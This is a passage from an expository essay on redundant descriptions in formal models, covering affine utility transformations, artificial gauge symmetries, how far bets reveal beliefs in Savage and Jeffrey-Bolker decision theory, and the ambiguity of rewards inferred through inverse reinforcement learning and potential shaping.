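The same analysis works for utility. Let the models be all the utility functions that assign numbers to an evening at home, a film and a concert. We translate each one into the preferences among lotteries that it represents, and give the preferences only identity arrows. The arrows we put between the utility functions then determine what this translation forgets.

| Arrows between utility functions | Do u and 2u + 3 count as the same agent? | Arrows from a constant utility to itself | What translation into preferences forgets |
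|---|---|---|---|
| Identities only | No | One | Structure |
| One arrow from u to each function of the form au + b, with a > 0 | Yes | One | Nothing |
| A separate arrow for each choice of a > 0 and b | Yes | Infinitely many | Stuff, but only for the indifferent agent |

If the only arrows are identities, the utilities (0, 4, 10) and (3, 11, 23) belong to different agents, even though their preferences are the same. The translation from utilities to preferences is then not full, and it forgets the zero and unit of the scale. This is the third sort of redundancy, like the paint on the billiard balls.

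Adding the affine arrows makes the translation full because, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, any two utility functions for the same preferences are related by some choice of a and b. In active inference, the unit of utility matters, so we could use a smaller set of arrows that allows u to become u + b but not 2u.

A non-constant utility function has no symmetry except the identity. If au + b leaves the utilities (0, 4, 10) unchanged, then b = 0 because 0 must map to 0, and a = 1 because 4 must then map to 4. Any two outcomes with different utilities determine a and b in the same way.

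If an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, its utility function u has a constant value c, and replacing u with au + b changes nothing whenever b = (1 − a)c. If c is 5, for example, 2u − 5 and 3u − 10 both equal 5. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves −40 unchanged in the same way, since 1.8 × (−40) + 32 = −40. Someone who saw two thermometers both reading −40 could not tell from this whether they used the same scale. Similarly, an indifferent agent's preferences give no basis for fixing a unit of utility.

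Bradley and Weatherall raise the worry, in the context of physics, that extra symmetries might be just an accident of how we defined the arrows. Anyone could give a spacetime metric new "symmetries" by stipulating a separate arrow for adding zero once, twice or three times. Those arrows never change anything, but the arrow 2u − 5 is a real change of scale. It turns the utilities (0, 4, 10) into (−5, 3, 15), though it has no effect on an indifferent agent with a constant utility of 5.

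The scale itself also involves a trade-off between structure and freedom. If a line lets us tell which of two points is higher and compare distances, but has no marked zero or unit, then any point can represent the evening at home and any higher point can represent the concert. The film must then go four tenths of the way from the first point to the second. This freedom to choose points is redundancy of the first sort, like the choice of vectors for North and East. Marking a 0 and a 1 on the line removes all its symmetries except the identity. But (0, 4, 10) and (3, 11, 23) then become different descriptions of one agent, because they sit differently relative to the marks. Adding the marks therefore replaces redundancy of the first sort with redundancy of the third.

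### Artificial gauge freedom

The number of equivalent descriptions is also a poor measure of surplus because we can increase it at will. Pitts (2022), in *First-Class Constraints, Gauge Transformations, de-Ockhamization, and Triviality*, starts with a particle that moves along a line and has no forces acting on it. Its position x obeys x'' = 0, and nobody thinks this theory has any gauge freedom. Pitts then replaces x with the sum of two quantities, x + y, so the equation becomes x'' + y'' = 0. We can add any function of time to y and subtract it from x without changing the sum. For example, a particle moving at 3 metres per second could be described by x = 3t and y = 0, or by x = 3t − sin t and y = sin t.

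The theory now has a gauge symmetry, but we have learned nothing about the particle. Pitts calls this trick "de-Ockhamization" because it uses two quantities where one would do. It works for any changing quantity in any theory of this general kind. Glymour does the same thing when he replaces force with gorce and morce. More generally, according to *In Which Sense Can We Say That First-Class Constraints Generate Gauge Transformations?* (2024), we can turn a transformation into a symmetry by adding terms that compensate for its effects.

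Physicists sometimes add gauge freedom for good reasons. In Proca's version of electromagnetism, the photon has mass, and the mass term depends on A itself. Replacing A with A + dχ changes this term, so the theory has no gauge freedom. Stueckelberg's version adds a field φ and replaces A in the mass term with A + dφ. Adding dχ to A and subtracting χ from φ then leaves the theory unchanged. Fixing the gauge by setting φ = 0 recovers Proca's version.

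Pitts reports that physicists generally regard the two versions as one theory, although Proca's has four fields at each point of space and Stueckelberg's has five. Pitts (2024), in *Does a Second-Class Primary Constraint Generate a Gauge Transformation?*, adds that physicists use this equivalence to show that the quantum theory is consistent in two ways, each of which is easier to prove in a different version. So gauge freedom can be useful even when it is artificial.

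Bradley argues that whether splitting a quantity in two adds symmetries depends on how we match the theories. They make the same predictions only if we match the position in the original theory with the sum x + y in the new one. Shifts between x and y leave this sum unchanged, so they all correspond to the identity in the original. On Bradley's account, one theory has excess structure relative to another only if a single translation both preserves the empirical content and forgets structure, so we can't count symmetries under one translation and compare predictions under another.

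*Artificial vs Substantial Gauge Symmetries* (2018) proposes a test for telling artificial gauge symmetries from substantial ones. A gauge symmetry is artificial if we can rewrite the theory using local quantities that the symmetry leaves unchanged, where "local" means that each quantity belongs to a particular place. Stueckelberg's A + dφ is such a quantity. Finding such a rewriting shows that the symmetry is artificial, but failing to find one is only provisional evidence that it is substantial, because someone may find one later. Berghofer and colleagues count artificial gauge symmetries as genuine surplus and substantial ones as something else, though they warn that quantum theory may make the distinction less clear.

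We could split an agent's utility in the same way, into enjoyment and duty. The film's utility of 4 could then be 1 for enjoyment and 3 for duty, or 6 and −2, and the agent would choose the same evenings either way. If choices are the only evidence, the split is as artificial as gorce and morce, and the modeller can undo it by going back to the sum. The split would no longer be artificial if the modeller could measure enjoyment independently.

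## Can an agent's beliefs be separated from its desires?

Choices alone do not fully separate an agent's beliefs from its desires. A likely outcome that matters little can contribute as much to expected utility as an unlikely one that matters a lot. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided this problem by offering the agent lotteries with stated probabilities. Most real decisions don't come with stated probabilities, so a modeller has to infer both beliefs and desires from the same set of preferences.

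### Savage's constant acts

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic method for separating beliefs from desires in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His model contains states, which are ways the world might be, and consequences, which are things that might happen to the agent. An act assigns a consequence to every state. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, then exactly one probability function over the states, combined with a utility function over the consequences, ranks the acts as the agent does. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

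We infer an agent's probabilities from its bets. To find out whether it thinks rain is more likely than snow, we offer it a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it snows. Choosing the first bet shows that the agent thinks rain is more likely, provided that the prize is worth as much to it in the rain as in the snow. Warm gloves would be a poor prize because they are probably worth more to the agent in the snow.

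Savage therefore relied on constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* (2015) that he needed only two of them, one better than the other, to derive the probabilities. But to derive the utilities, he tacitly assumed that every consequence has a constant act, and many of these acts are impossible.

In Savage's own example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. One possible consequence is a six-egg omelette, so Savage's theory requires an act that produces a good six-egg omelette in every state, including the one where the sixth egg is rotten.

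Describing the consequences differently doesn't help much. In another of Savage's examples, a woman must buy either a tennis racquet or a bathing suit before she knows whether a picnic will be near water. Savage saw that owning a bathing suit could not count as a consequence, because its value depends on where the picnic is. He proposed fuller descriptions, such as a refreshing swim with friends. But a constant act would then have to give her the swim even if the picnic is nowhere near water. Describing a consequence more fully makes its value depend less on the state, but often makes the consequence impossible in some states.

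We could replace each consequence with a sum of money that the agent values just as much. Gaifman and Liu reject this because it gives up the main attraction of Savage's system, its ability to evaluate consequences other than winning or losing money and goods.

Their repair keeps only two constant acts. Suppose the cook's are carrying on as he is, with utility 0, and receiving £20, with utility 1. His bets for the £20 show that he thinks the egg is 50 per cent likely to be good. We then ask him about an act that produces the six-egg omelette if the egg is good and leaves him as he is if it is rotten. If he values this act as much as a 40 per cent chance of £20, the omelette has utility 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in the state where the egg is good, and he never has to imagine making it with a rotten egg.

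Gaifman and Liu call such utilities context-dependent, because a consequence's value may vary between states. They prove that expected utility still represents the agent's preferences among acts with finitely many consequences, which they think is enough for human decisions. Their approach removes most of the impossible acts, but the £20 must still be worth the same to the cook whether the egg is good or rotten. Otherwise, the 50 per cent figure and the utilities based on it are wrong.

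### What bets leave open

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, argues that Savage's unique probability depends on the convention that constant acts, which give the same prize in every state, also give the same utility in every state. The axioms do not imply this, and the agent's choices can neither confirm nor refute it.

An example that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter shows why this matters. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, supposes that Mr Smith is a surgeon and that Mrs Smith wants his expert opinion of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets on the operation and finds that he is indifferent between winning a prize if it succeeds and winning the same prize if it fails. Two descriptions of him fit this equally well, if we give winning nothing a utility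 of 0 in both states:

| Description of Mr Smith | State | Probability | Utility of the prize | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure about the operation | Success | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| | Failure | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Confident of success | Success | 0.8 | 6.25 | 5 |
| | Failure | 0.2 | 25 | 5 |

On the second description, money would be worth four times as much to him if his wife died, perhaps because he would stop working. He thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of survival, but an observer who assumes that the prize is worth the same to him whether or not she survives will conclude that he thinks it is 50 per cent.

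Karni gives the general rule. Let γ(s) be any positive number for each state s, within some finite bound. If we multiply each state's probability by γ(s), rescale the results to sum to one, and divide every utility in that state by γ(s), the agent's preferences among acts stay the same. In the table, γ is 1.6 for success and 0.4 for failure.

Savage's axioms exclude some utilities that depend on the state. In one of Baccelli's variations, Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, so £x would have utility x if the operation succeeded but √x if it failed. He thinks failure is 50 per cent likely. Suppose he can bet either on failure or on another event, which has a probability of 10 per cent and can occur only if the operation succeeds. With a prize of £100, the bet on failure has expected utility 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other bet has 0.1 × 100 = 10. With a prize of £9, the expected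 utilities are 1.5 and 0.9. His choices therefore suggest that he thinks failure less likely than the other event when the prize is £100, but more likely when it is £9. This inconsistency violates an axiom, so the decision theorist can tell that something is wrong. If money were simply worth four times as much after failure, he would prefer the same bet whatever the prize, and his choices would not violate the axioms.

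Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, shows that the bets then reveal little about belief. We could describe every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms as having the same probabilities, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to utility. We can't even tell from an agent's behaviour whether it gives a state zero probability. An agent that thinks a state is impossible ignores what its acts would yield there, but so does an agent that thinks the state is likely and would not care about anything if it occurred. Baccelli's earlier paper gives the example of a political expert who is sure that a certain candidate will win, and thinks this would be such a disaster that no winnings would matter to her afterwards. She refuses to bet on the candidate, so she appears to be confident that he will lose.

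We can learn more about an agent's desires from its bets than about its beliefs. Karni's rule multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same positive number, so in any state with a positive probability, the order of the consequences, the ratios between differences in utility, and the agent's attitude to risk stay the same. But we can't learn from the bets how much a prize is worth in one state compared with another.

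*State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) shows that the probabilities an observer attributes to someone can depend on the choice of currency. Suppose the exchange rate tomorrow will be 100, 125 or 150 yen to the dollar. A woman is indifferent among three tickets, one for each rate, that pay a dollar if the exchange rate is the one on the ticket. If a dollar has the same utility for her at every rate, she must think the three rates are equally likely. In yen, however, the tickets' prizes are worth 100, 125 and 150. If a yen has the same utility for her at every rate, and her utility is proportional to the number of yen she wins, then her probabilities multiplied by 100, 125 and 150 must be equal, which makes them about 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270. Her preferences are the same in both cases. An observer who assumes that the dollar has constant utility and one who assumes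 that the yen does would each find a unique probability function, but the two functions would differ.

Baccelli also considers probabilities and utilities that vary with the act. Suppose Mr Smith thinks that any outcome he bets on becomes 80 per cent likely, but that he would enjoy the winnings less, at a utility of 6.25. Each bet again has an expected utility of 0.8 × 6.25 = 5, so he would bet just like a man who thinks the chances are even and values the prize at 10.

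### Ranking propositions instead of acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without constant acts, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Acts, states and consequences are all propositions in this theory, and the agent has preferences among propositions such as "I go swimming with friends" and "I get cramp". Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a value V(A), which measures how much the agent would welcome the news that A is true.

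If A can come true in two mutually exclusive ways, A₁ and A₂, its value is their average, weighted by probability:

V(A) = [P(A₁)V(A₁) + P(A₂)V(A₂)] / [P(A₁) + P(A₂)].

Suppose swimming with cramp has probability 0.1 and value −10, and swimming without cramp has probability 0.4 and value 5. Then the value of swimming is their probability-weighted average, (−1 + 2)/0.5 = 2. We can divide swimming with cramp further, since the swimmer may or may not drown. According to Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, we can divide every proposition in this way, so no proposition has a value that is independent of what the agent believes.

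Two of Bolker's axioms are peculiar to this approach. The averaging axiom requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when they can't both be true. The impartiality axiom concerns a test for whether two equally ranked propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B both have value 0, C has value 10 and probability 0.1, and no two of the three can be true together. If A also has probability 0.1, "A or C" has value 1/0.2 = 5. If B has probability 0.3, "B or C" has value 1/0.4 = 2.5. The agent is indifferent between the two combinations only if A and B are equally probable. The axiom requires this test to have the same result for every such C that is not ranked level with A and B. Broome notes that the axiom is hard to explain without already assuming expected utility.

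These preferences determine P and V less tightly than Savage's do. The algebra is easiest if we define Q(A) = P(A) × V(A). When A and B are mutually exclusive, both P and Q simply add, and value is the ratio Q/P. Bolker proved that two pairs of functions represent the same preferences exactly when they are related by

Q' = aQ + bP
P' = cQ + dP

where ad − bc > 0, and P' is positive for every proposition and equals one for the proposition that is certain to be true. The new values are V' = (aV + b)/(cV + d). This change keeps the order of any two propositions A and B, because

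V'(A) − V'(B) = (ad − bc)[V(A) − V(B)] / {[cV(A) + d][cV(B) + d]}.

Everything on the right except V(A) − V(B) is positive, so the new difference has the same sign as the old one.

If c = 0, then d = 1, so the probabilities stay the same and the transformation is just the familiar change of zero and unit for value. If c is not zero, some of what counts as value in the first description counts as probability in the second. The size of c is limited because cV + d must stay positive. For instance, if V lies between −1 and 1 and d = 1, c can be any number between −1 and 1.

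Probability is unique if V has neither an upper nor a lower bound, because any c other than zero would then make some probabilities negative. Lacking only one of the bounds is not enough. For example, if V runs from 0 upwards without limit, we can replace it with V/(1 + V), which never exceeds 1, and adjust the probabilities to match. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, describes the condition geometrically. Probability is unique exactly when the combinations of P and Q that are never negative are all multiples of P, rather than spreading out in two dimensions.

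It is hard to say what unbounded value means in terms of preferences. An agent with unbounded values cannot have a best or worst proposition, but Broome points out that some agents with bounded values also lack one. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists two ways to make probability unique without unbounded values, both of which add information about the agent's beliefs directly. We can add judgements about which propositions are more probable, or judgements that the agent is equally confident of two propositions.

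Savage gets a unique probability function from an agent's preferences partly because he uses more preferences than Jeffrey does. Savage's agent has to rank every assignment of consequences to states, even impossible ones. Broome's example is a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although no coin toss can determine the weather. Jeffrey's agent keeps its actual beliefs about what causes what and never has to consider such a gamble. Leaving out the impossible gambles removes one kind of surplus structure but adds to another, because more pairs of probability and value functions then describe the same agent.

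### A fork in the road

A traveller comes to a fork and can go left or right. In what we can call Left World, the left path leads to a rich city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller thinks both worlds are equally likely, is undecided about which way to go, and regards the choice as independent of the world, so each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. Now let P' = P + 0.5Q and Q' = Q:

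| Proposition | P | V | Q | P' | V' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Right path in Left World | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Left path in Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.1875 | −0.667 |
| Right path in Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Left path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5625 | 0.222 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0.4375 | −0.286 |

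The four new probabilities still sum to one because the four values of Q sum to zero. The traveller prefers to go left on both descriptions, and all the propositions in the table keep their order. But the good combinations are now more probable and less valuable, while the bad ones are less probable and worse.

The path and the world were independent on the first description, but they are correlated on the second. The probability of Left World is 0.375/0.5625, or about 0.667, given that the traveller goes left, and 0.125/0.4375, or about 0.286, given that the traveller goes right. Choosing the left path is therefore evidence that the city is there. Preferences of Jeffrey's kind do not determine here whether an agent regards its own choice as evidence about the world, even though this looks like a fact about its beliefs.

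This result depends on evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how welcome the news of them would be. Many philosophers reject this approach because of cases like a prisoner's dilemma between twins, which Broome discusses. You and your twin each receive 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one receives 7 and the other receives nothing. Suppose you expect your twin to do the same as you with probability 0.9. Under evidential decision theory, being nice then has value 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and being nasty has value 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6, so being nice is better. But your choice has no effect on your twin's, and whatever she does, you would gain by being nasty. Under causal decision theory, you should therefore be nasty. Broome thinks Jeffrey's theory may be wrong about what to do but works well as a theory of which news is better.

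Bolker's transformations can change what a causal decision theorist would choose, so the descriptions they relate are not equivalent for an agent that reasons causally. Suppose the left path has value 1 in Left World and −0.8 in Right World, the right path has value −0.1 in both, and all four combinations are equally likely. Evidential and causal decision theory both recommend the left path, with an average value of 0.1 against −0.1. After the transformation P' = P + Q and Q' = Q, evidential decision theory still favours the left path, by 0.09 to −0.11. A causal decision theorist ignores what the choice reveals about the world and uses the overall probabilities of the two worlds, which are now 0.725 and 0.275. The left path's new values are 0.5 and −4, so its average is 0.725 × 0.5 − 0.275 × 4 ≈ −0.74, which is worse than the right path's −0.11.

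### Which descriptions attribute the same beliefs?

Mr Smith's two descriptions both use probabilities, but we can also represent belief with numbers that break the laws of probability. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that we can use such numbers to represent any preferences that fit expected utility theory, if we combine them with utilities by a different rule. So an agent that we can represent as having probabilities may not actually have them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, also deny that we can use representation theorems to establish what degrees of belief are.

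Zynda's example replaces each probability p with 9p + 1. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, compares it with four other alternatives and asks which of them say something different about the agent. We can apply all of them to the walker who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely, and whose utilities are 5 for carrying an umbrella, 0 for getting wet, and 10 for being dry without one:

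| Representation | Belief in rain | Belief in no rain | Value of taking the umbrella | Value of leaving it | Views that count it as equivalent to the standard one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: p | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 | All |
| Scaled: 10p | 6 | 4 | 50 | 40 | Scalar realism, structural realism, constructivism |
| Zynda's: 9p + 1 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 45 | 36 | Structural realism, constructivism |
| Multiplicative: 10^p | 3.98 | 2.51 | 100,000 | 10,000 | Structural realism, constructivism |
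| With a risk function: p² | 0.36 | 0.16 | 5 | 4 | Constructivism |
| With state-dependent utility | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | Constructivism |

Each row uses its own rule for combining belief with utility, but the walker takes the umbrella in every case. In Zynda's version, we multiply each utility by the degree of belief, subtract the utility, and add up the results. Leaving the umbrella has utility 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its value is 4.6 × 10 − 10 = 36, which is nine times the standard value. In the multiplicative version, we raise each degree of belief to the power of the utility and multiply the results. The fifth row adds a risk function, which takes the square root of the degree of belief before we use it. In the last row, the utilities are three times the standard ones if it rains and half the standard ones if it doesn't.

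Constructivists think preferences are basic and probabilities only describe their pattern. Since all six representations describe the same preferences, constructivists see no real difference between them. Realists think degrees of belief are psychological states that help cause preferences. Elliott distinguishes three kinds of realism, which differ in how much of the representation they take to reflect those states.

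Numerical realism holds that at most one set of numbers correctly represents an agent's degrees of belief. Elliott finds this assumption in the philosopher Alan Hájek's reply to Zynda. Hájek understood probabilism as the view that rational degrees of belief obey the standard probability axioms, so a function such as 9p + 1 isn't a probability function. Elliott agrees that it isn't, but objects that only functions can obey those axioms. Degrees of belief are states of an agent, and there may be several accurate ways to put numbers on them, as there are for length.

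Scalar realists accept that the unit for measuring degrees of belief is arbitrary. If the utilities and the expected utility rule stay the same, multiplying every degree of belief by the same positive number, such as 10, doesn't change the agent's preferences. No other kind of change to the degrees of belief is guaranteed to preserve them. Decision theorists treat the zero and unit of utility as arbitrary for the same reason.

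Structural realists, including Elliott, also allow changes in the rule. Suppose we recorded lengths as powers of ten, so that rods of 2 and 3 metres measured 100 and 1,000. To find their combined length, we would multiply the readings instead of adding them, and 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 is the reading for 5 metres. We would have to rewrite every physical law that mentions length, but the rods would not have changed. In the same way, 10^p and its matching rule are a rewriting of p and expected utility.

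To stop this from becoming constructivism, Elliott sets conditions on what counts as a rewriting. In expected utility theory, belief and utility are independent, since any probability function can go with any utility function, and the new theory must keep this independence. One reversible rule must convert every old degree of belief into a new one, and another must do the same for utilities. Finally, each pair of belief and utility functions in the old theory must produce the same preferences as its counterpart in the new one.

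The walker's state-dependent utilities fail this test. The standard description gives carrying the umbrella a utility of 5 in both states, but the new one gives it 15 in the rain and 2.5 otherwise, and no rule can convert 5 into both numbers. The description of Mr Smith as confident fails in the same way, because the prize's utility of 10 becomes 6.25 after success and 25 after failure. Elliott's conditions also count against Bolker's transformations. The traveller's four combinations all have a probability of 0.25 before the transformation but different probabilities after it, so no rule for converting probabilities produces the new description.

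The risk function is harder to classify. Elliott's usual reading of the fifth row is that the walker has different beliefs and an attitude to risk that compensates for the difference. But we could also treat the degree of belief and the risk function as two components of what expected utility theory describes as a single belief. The fifth row would then describe the same walker in more detail, though the 0.36 alone would not represent what the 0.6 represents.

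Zynda suggested that the real properties of belief are at most those that all the rival functions share. Many philosophers have taken this to mean that only the order matters, so the walker thinks rain is more likely than not, but there is no fact about how much more. Elliott rejects the principle because it would also imply that length has no additive structure. When rods are laid end to end, their lengths add on the metre scale and multiply on the scale of powers of ten. Neither operation is common to both scales, yet both express the same fact about the rods. If the principle covered state-dependent utilities, it would not preserve even the order, since the last row of the table makes rain the less likely outcome.

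We can use Elliott's account to work out which descriptions would attribute the same beliefs if realism is true, but not which beliefs an agent has. Structural realists hold that the two descriptions of Mr Smith attribute different beliefs to him, but his bets fit both.

### What evidence adds

Watching an agent learn in the ordinary way helps less than one might expect in separating its beliefs from its desires, even though beliefs respond to evidence in a way that desires usually do not. Suppose Mr Smith sees a test result that is three times as likely if the operation will succeed as if it will fail. By Bayes' rule, the odds he assigns to success triple. His probability of success rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if he was unsure, or from 0.8 to about 0.92 if he was confident.

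But on either description, a bet on success is now worth three times as much to him as a bet on failure. For the unsure Mr Smith, the products are 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. For the confident one, they are about 0.923 × 6.25 = 5.77 and 0.077 × 25 = 1.92. We can therefore tell from his bets how far the evidence moved him, but not how confident he was beforehand.

Evidence that fixes the probability itself is more useful. Suppose the hospital reports that 60 per cent of such operations succeed, and Mr Smith adopts this figure in place of his own. If the prize is worth 10 to him in either case, he will prefer to bet on success, which has an expected utility of 6, against 4 for failure. If it is worth 6.25 after success and 25 after failure, he will prefer to bet on failure, which has an expected utility of 10, against 3.75 for success. Once we know his utilities, we can work out what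 he believed before. This works only if he accepts the hospital's figure and the news does not change what money is worth to him.

We could also ask Mr Smith how he would bet if the chance of success were 60 per cent. In the 2015 paper, Baccelli discusses a theorem by Karni and the economist David Schmeidler that identifies beliefs using hypothetical preferences like this one. Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the problem must use preferences that go beyond the agent's choices. This is a serious drawback for economists who hold that choices are the only acceptable evidence.

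Karni tries to avoid that drawback by enlarging the set of choices. In his model, a person plans in advance what to do after each possible observation, and some of the actions affect what happens. For example, a patient might plan what diet to follow and what insurance to buy after each possible result of a cholesterol test. Karni then looks for a bet that leaves the patient equally well off in good or bad health. While she holds this bet, the test result should not change how strongly she prefers one diet to another, because she no longer has a stake in her health. A bet that meets this condition gives the modeller a prize of constant utility, which Savage had to assume. Karni then uses Bayes' rule to derive unique probabilities for before and after the observation.

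The method assumes that new information changes what people believe but not what they want, which Karni states as one of the basic ideas of the theory. It would fail for a patient who started to care less about money after hearing a bad result. The method also requires the available choices to include the offsetting bet. Such a bet may not exist for someone like the political expert, who would not care about any payoff if the candidate won.

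Mistakes about an agent's beliefs can matter in practice even when an observer has the agent's current preferences right. Karni describes an insurer that attributes the wrong probabilities and utilities to a customer whose efforts affect the risk. When new information arrives, the insurer may misjudge how the customer's preferences will change and offer a policy that the customer is willing to buy but that gives the wrong incentive to take care.

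Realists see no reason to rely on choices alone. Elliott suggests that degrees of belief are probably patterns of connections between brain cells, which we identify by their normal role in relation to both evidence and behaviour. If we know that Mr Smith has seen a thousand similar operations, of which 800 succeeded, we have reason to think the second description fits him even before he makes any bets. A constructivist can reply that we are assuming he drew a sensible conclusion from his experience, which is what an observer of his beliefs would want to find out.

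Mrs Smith could also just ask Mr Smith what he believes. Baccelli calls this the direct approach, and says economists prefer bets partly because they want to find the beliefs a person is ready to act on. But on the second description, Mr Smith does act on his 80 per cent estimate every time he bets. The decision theorist gets 50 per cent by wrongly guessing what the money would be worth to Mr Smith.

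## How much of a reward function can behaviour or preference data reveal?

Even if we know what an agent believes, its behaviour rarely determines its reward function. Most research on inferring rewards assumes that the agent understands its environment and that we know its discount factor γ, so the reward is the only unknown. Under these assumptions, we can still learn little about the reward if the agent always acts optimally. We can learn more if it sometimes makes mistakes, provided that it makes them less often when they lose more reward. In both cases, we can't tell from its behaviour whether the agent values something for its own sake or only for what it leads to.

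### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy with a high return. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy, or recordings of an expert following one, and looks for a reward function that explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to find reward functions for training artificial agents. They also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does.

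How accurately a reward function must be inferred depends on what it will be used for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any reward function that leads to good imitation is enough if the goal is only to imitate an expert. It has to match the expert's real preferences if the goal is to learn what the expert cares about.

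A reward of zero at every step fits any behaviour, because every policy then has a return of zero and is therefore optimal. To exclude this reward, Ng and Russell chose one under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by a margin, but nothing in the expert's behaviour shows that its own reward has a large margin. We can also exclude the zero reward by assuming that the expert takes each optimal action some of the time, because an expert with zero reward would then take every action some of the time. Neither method removes the ambiguity from potential shaping.

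### Potential shaping

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). We choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. We then add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s'. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

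The sum telescopes, because each state between the first and the last contributes its potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The term for the last state shrinks to zero as the run goes on forever, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). Since the agent can't choose where it starts, this change doesn't affect its choices.

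Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can move from Start to Mid for a reward of 0 and then from Mid to End for 10, or go straight from Start to End for 5. The return is 0.9 × 10 = 9 through Mid and 5 on the direct route, so the agent goes through Mid. Now let Φ(Mid) = 10 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. The reward for moving from Start to Mid becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the reward for moving from Mid to End becomes 10 − 10 = 0, and the reward for going straight to End is still 5, so the returns of the two routes are still 9 and 5.

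Under the original rewards, Mid looks like a means to an end, since the agent earns nothing for reaching it and 10 for moving on. After shaping, Mid looks like the goal, since moving on earns nothing. So whether the agent values Mid for itself is not invariant under shaping, and neither is the return it can expect once it is at Mid, which falls from 10 to 0. Shaping does preserve the difference in return between the agent's two options at Start, which is 4.

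When runs can end, the potential has to be zero in the states where they end, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. If we set Φ(End) = 50 in the original example, the route through Mid gains 0.81 × 50 = 40.5 and the direct route gains 0.9 × 50 = 45. The returns become 49.5 and 50, so the agent now prefers the direct route. The preference of the robot with an off switch also changed, for a similar reason, when we added 3 to each of its rewards.

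Engineers use shaping to help agents learn. An agent that is rewarded only when it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time before it gets any feedback. Shaping with a potential that rises as the agent nears the goal gives it feedback at every step without changing the optimal policies. So two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but differ in how quickly an agent learns from them.

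### The comparison with electromagnetism

The shaping term resembles dχ, which we can add to the electromagnetic potential without changing the field. Both come from differences in an arbitrary function between neighbouring points or states. If χ is constant, dχ is zero, and a constant Φ likewise adds nothing to the rewards when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, however, a constant potential k adds (γ − 1)k to every reward. This is why we could add 3 to all the corridor robot's rewards without affecting its choices. With γ = 0.9, adding 3 is the same as shaping with Φ = −30 in every state, and it raises every return by 30.

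With discounting, potential shaping has no counterpart to the constant gauge transformations that Nguyen and colleagues found useful in electromagnetism. Suppose the discount factor γ is below 1 and the shaping term is zero on every step. If a loop of n steps leads from a state s back to itself, then Φ(s) = γⁿΦ(s), so the potential Φ must be zero at s. If every state is on some loop, any potential that is not zero everywhere therefore changes the reward on some step.

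Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) work out the comparison in detail in *Calculus on MDPs*. They treat the shaping term as a discounted version of the gradient, which in ordinary calculus gives the slope of a function in each direction. They also define a curl, the counterpart of the electromagnetic field, as the difference between the returns of two two-step paths with the same start and finish. Suppose our agent could also go from Start to Side for a reward of 2, and from there to End for 5. That path returns 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, so the curl for the paths through Mid and Side is 9 − 6.5 = 2.5. Shaping can't change this number, because it changes both returns by the same amount, which depends only on the potentials at Start and End.

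Jenner and colleagues draw an analogy with classical mechanics, where adding the rate of change of any function to a system's Lagrangian doesn't affect its motion. They call the analogy far from perfect, because reinforcement learning usually uses discrete time steps and often involves chance.

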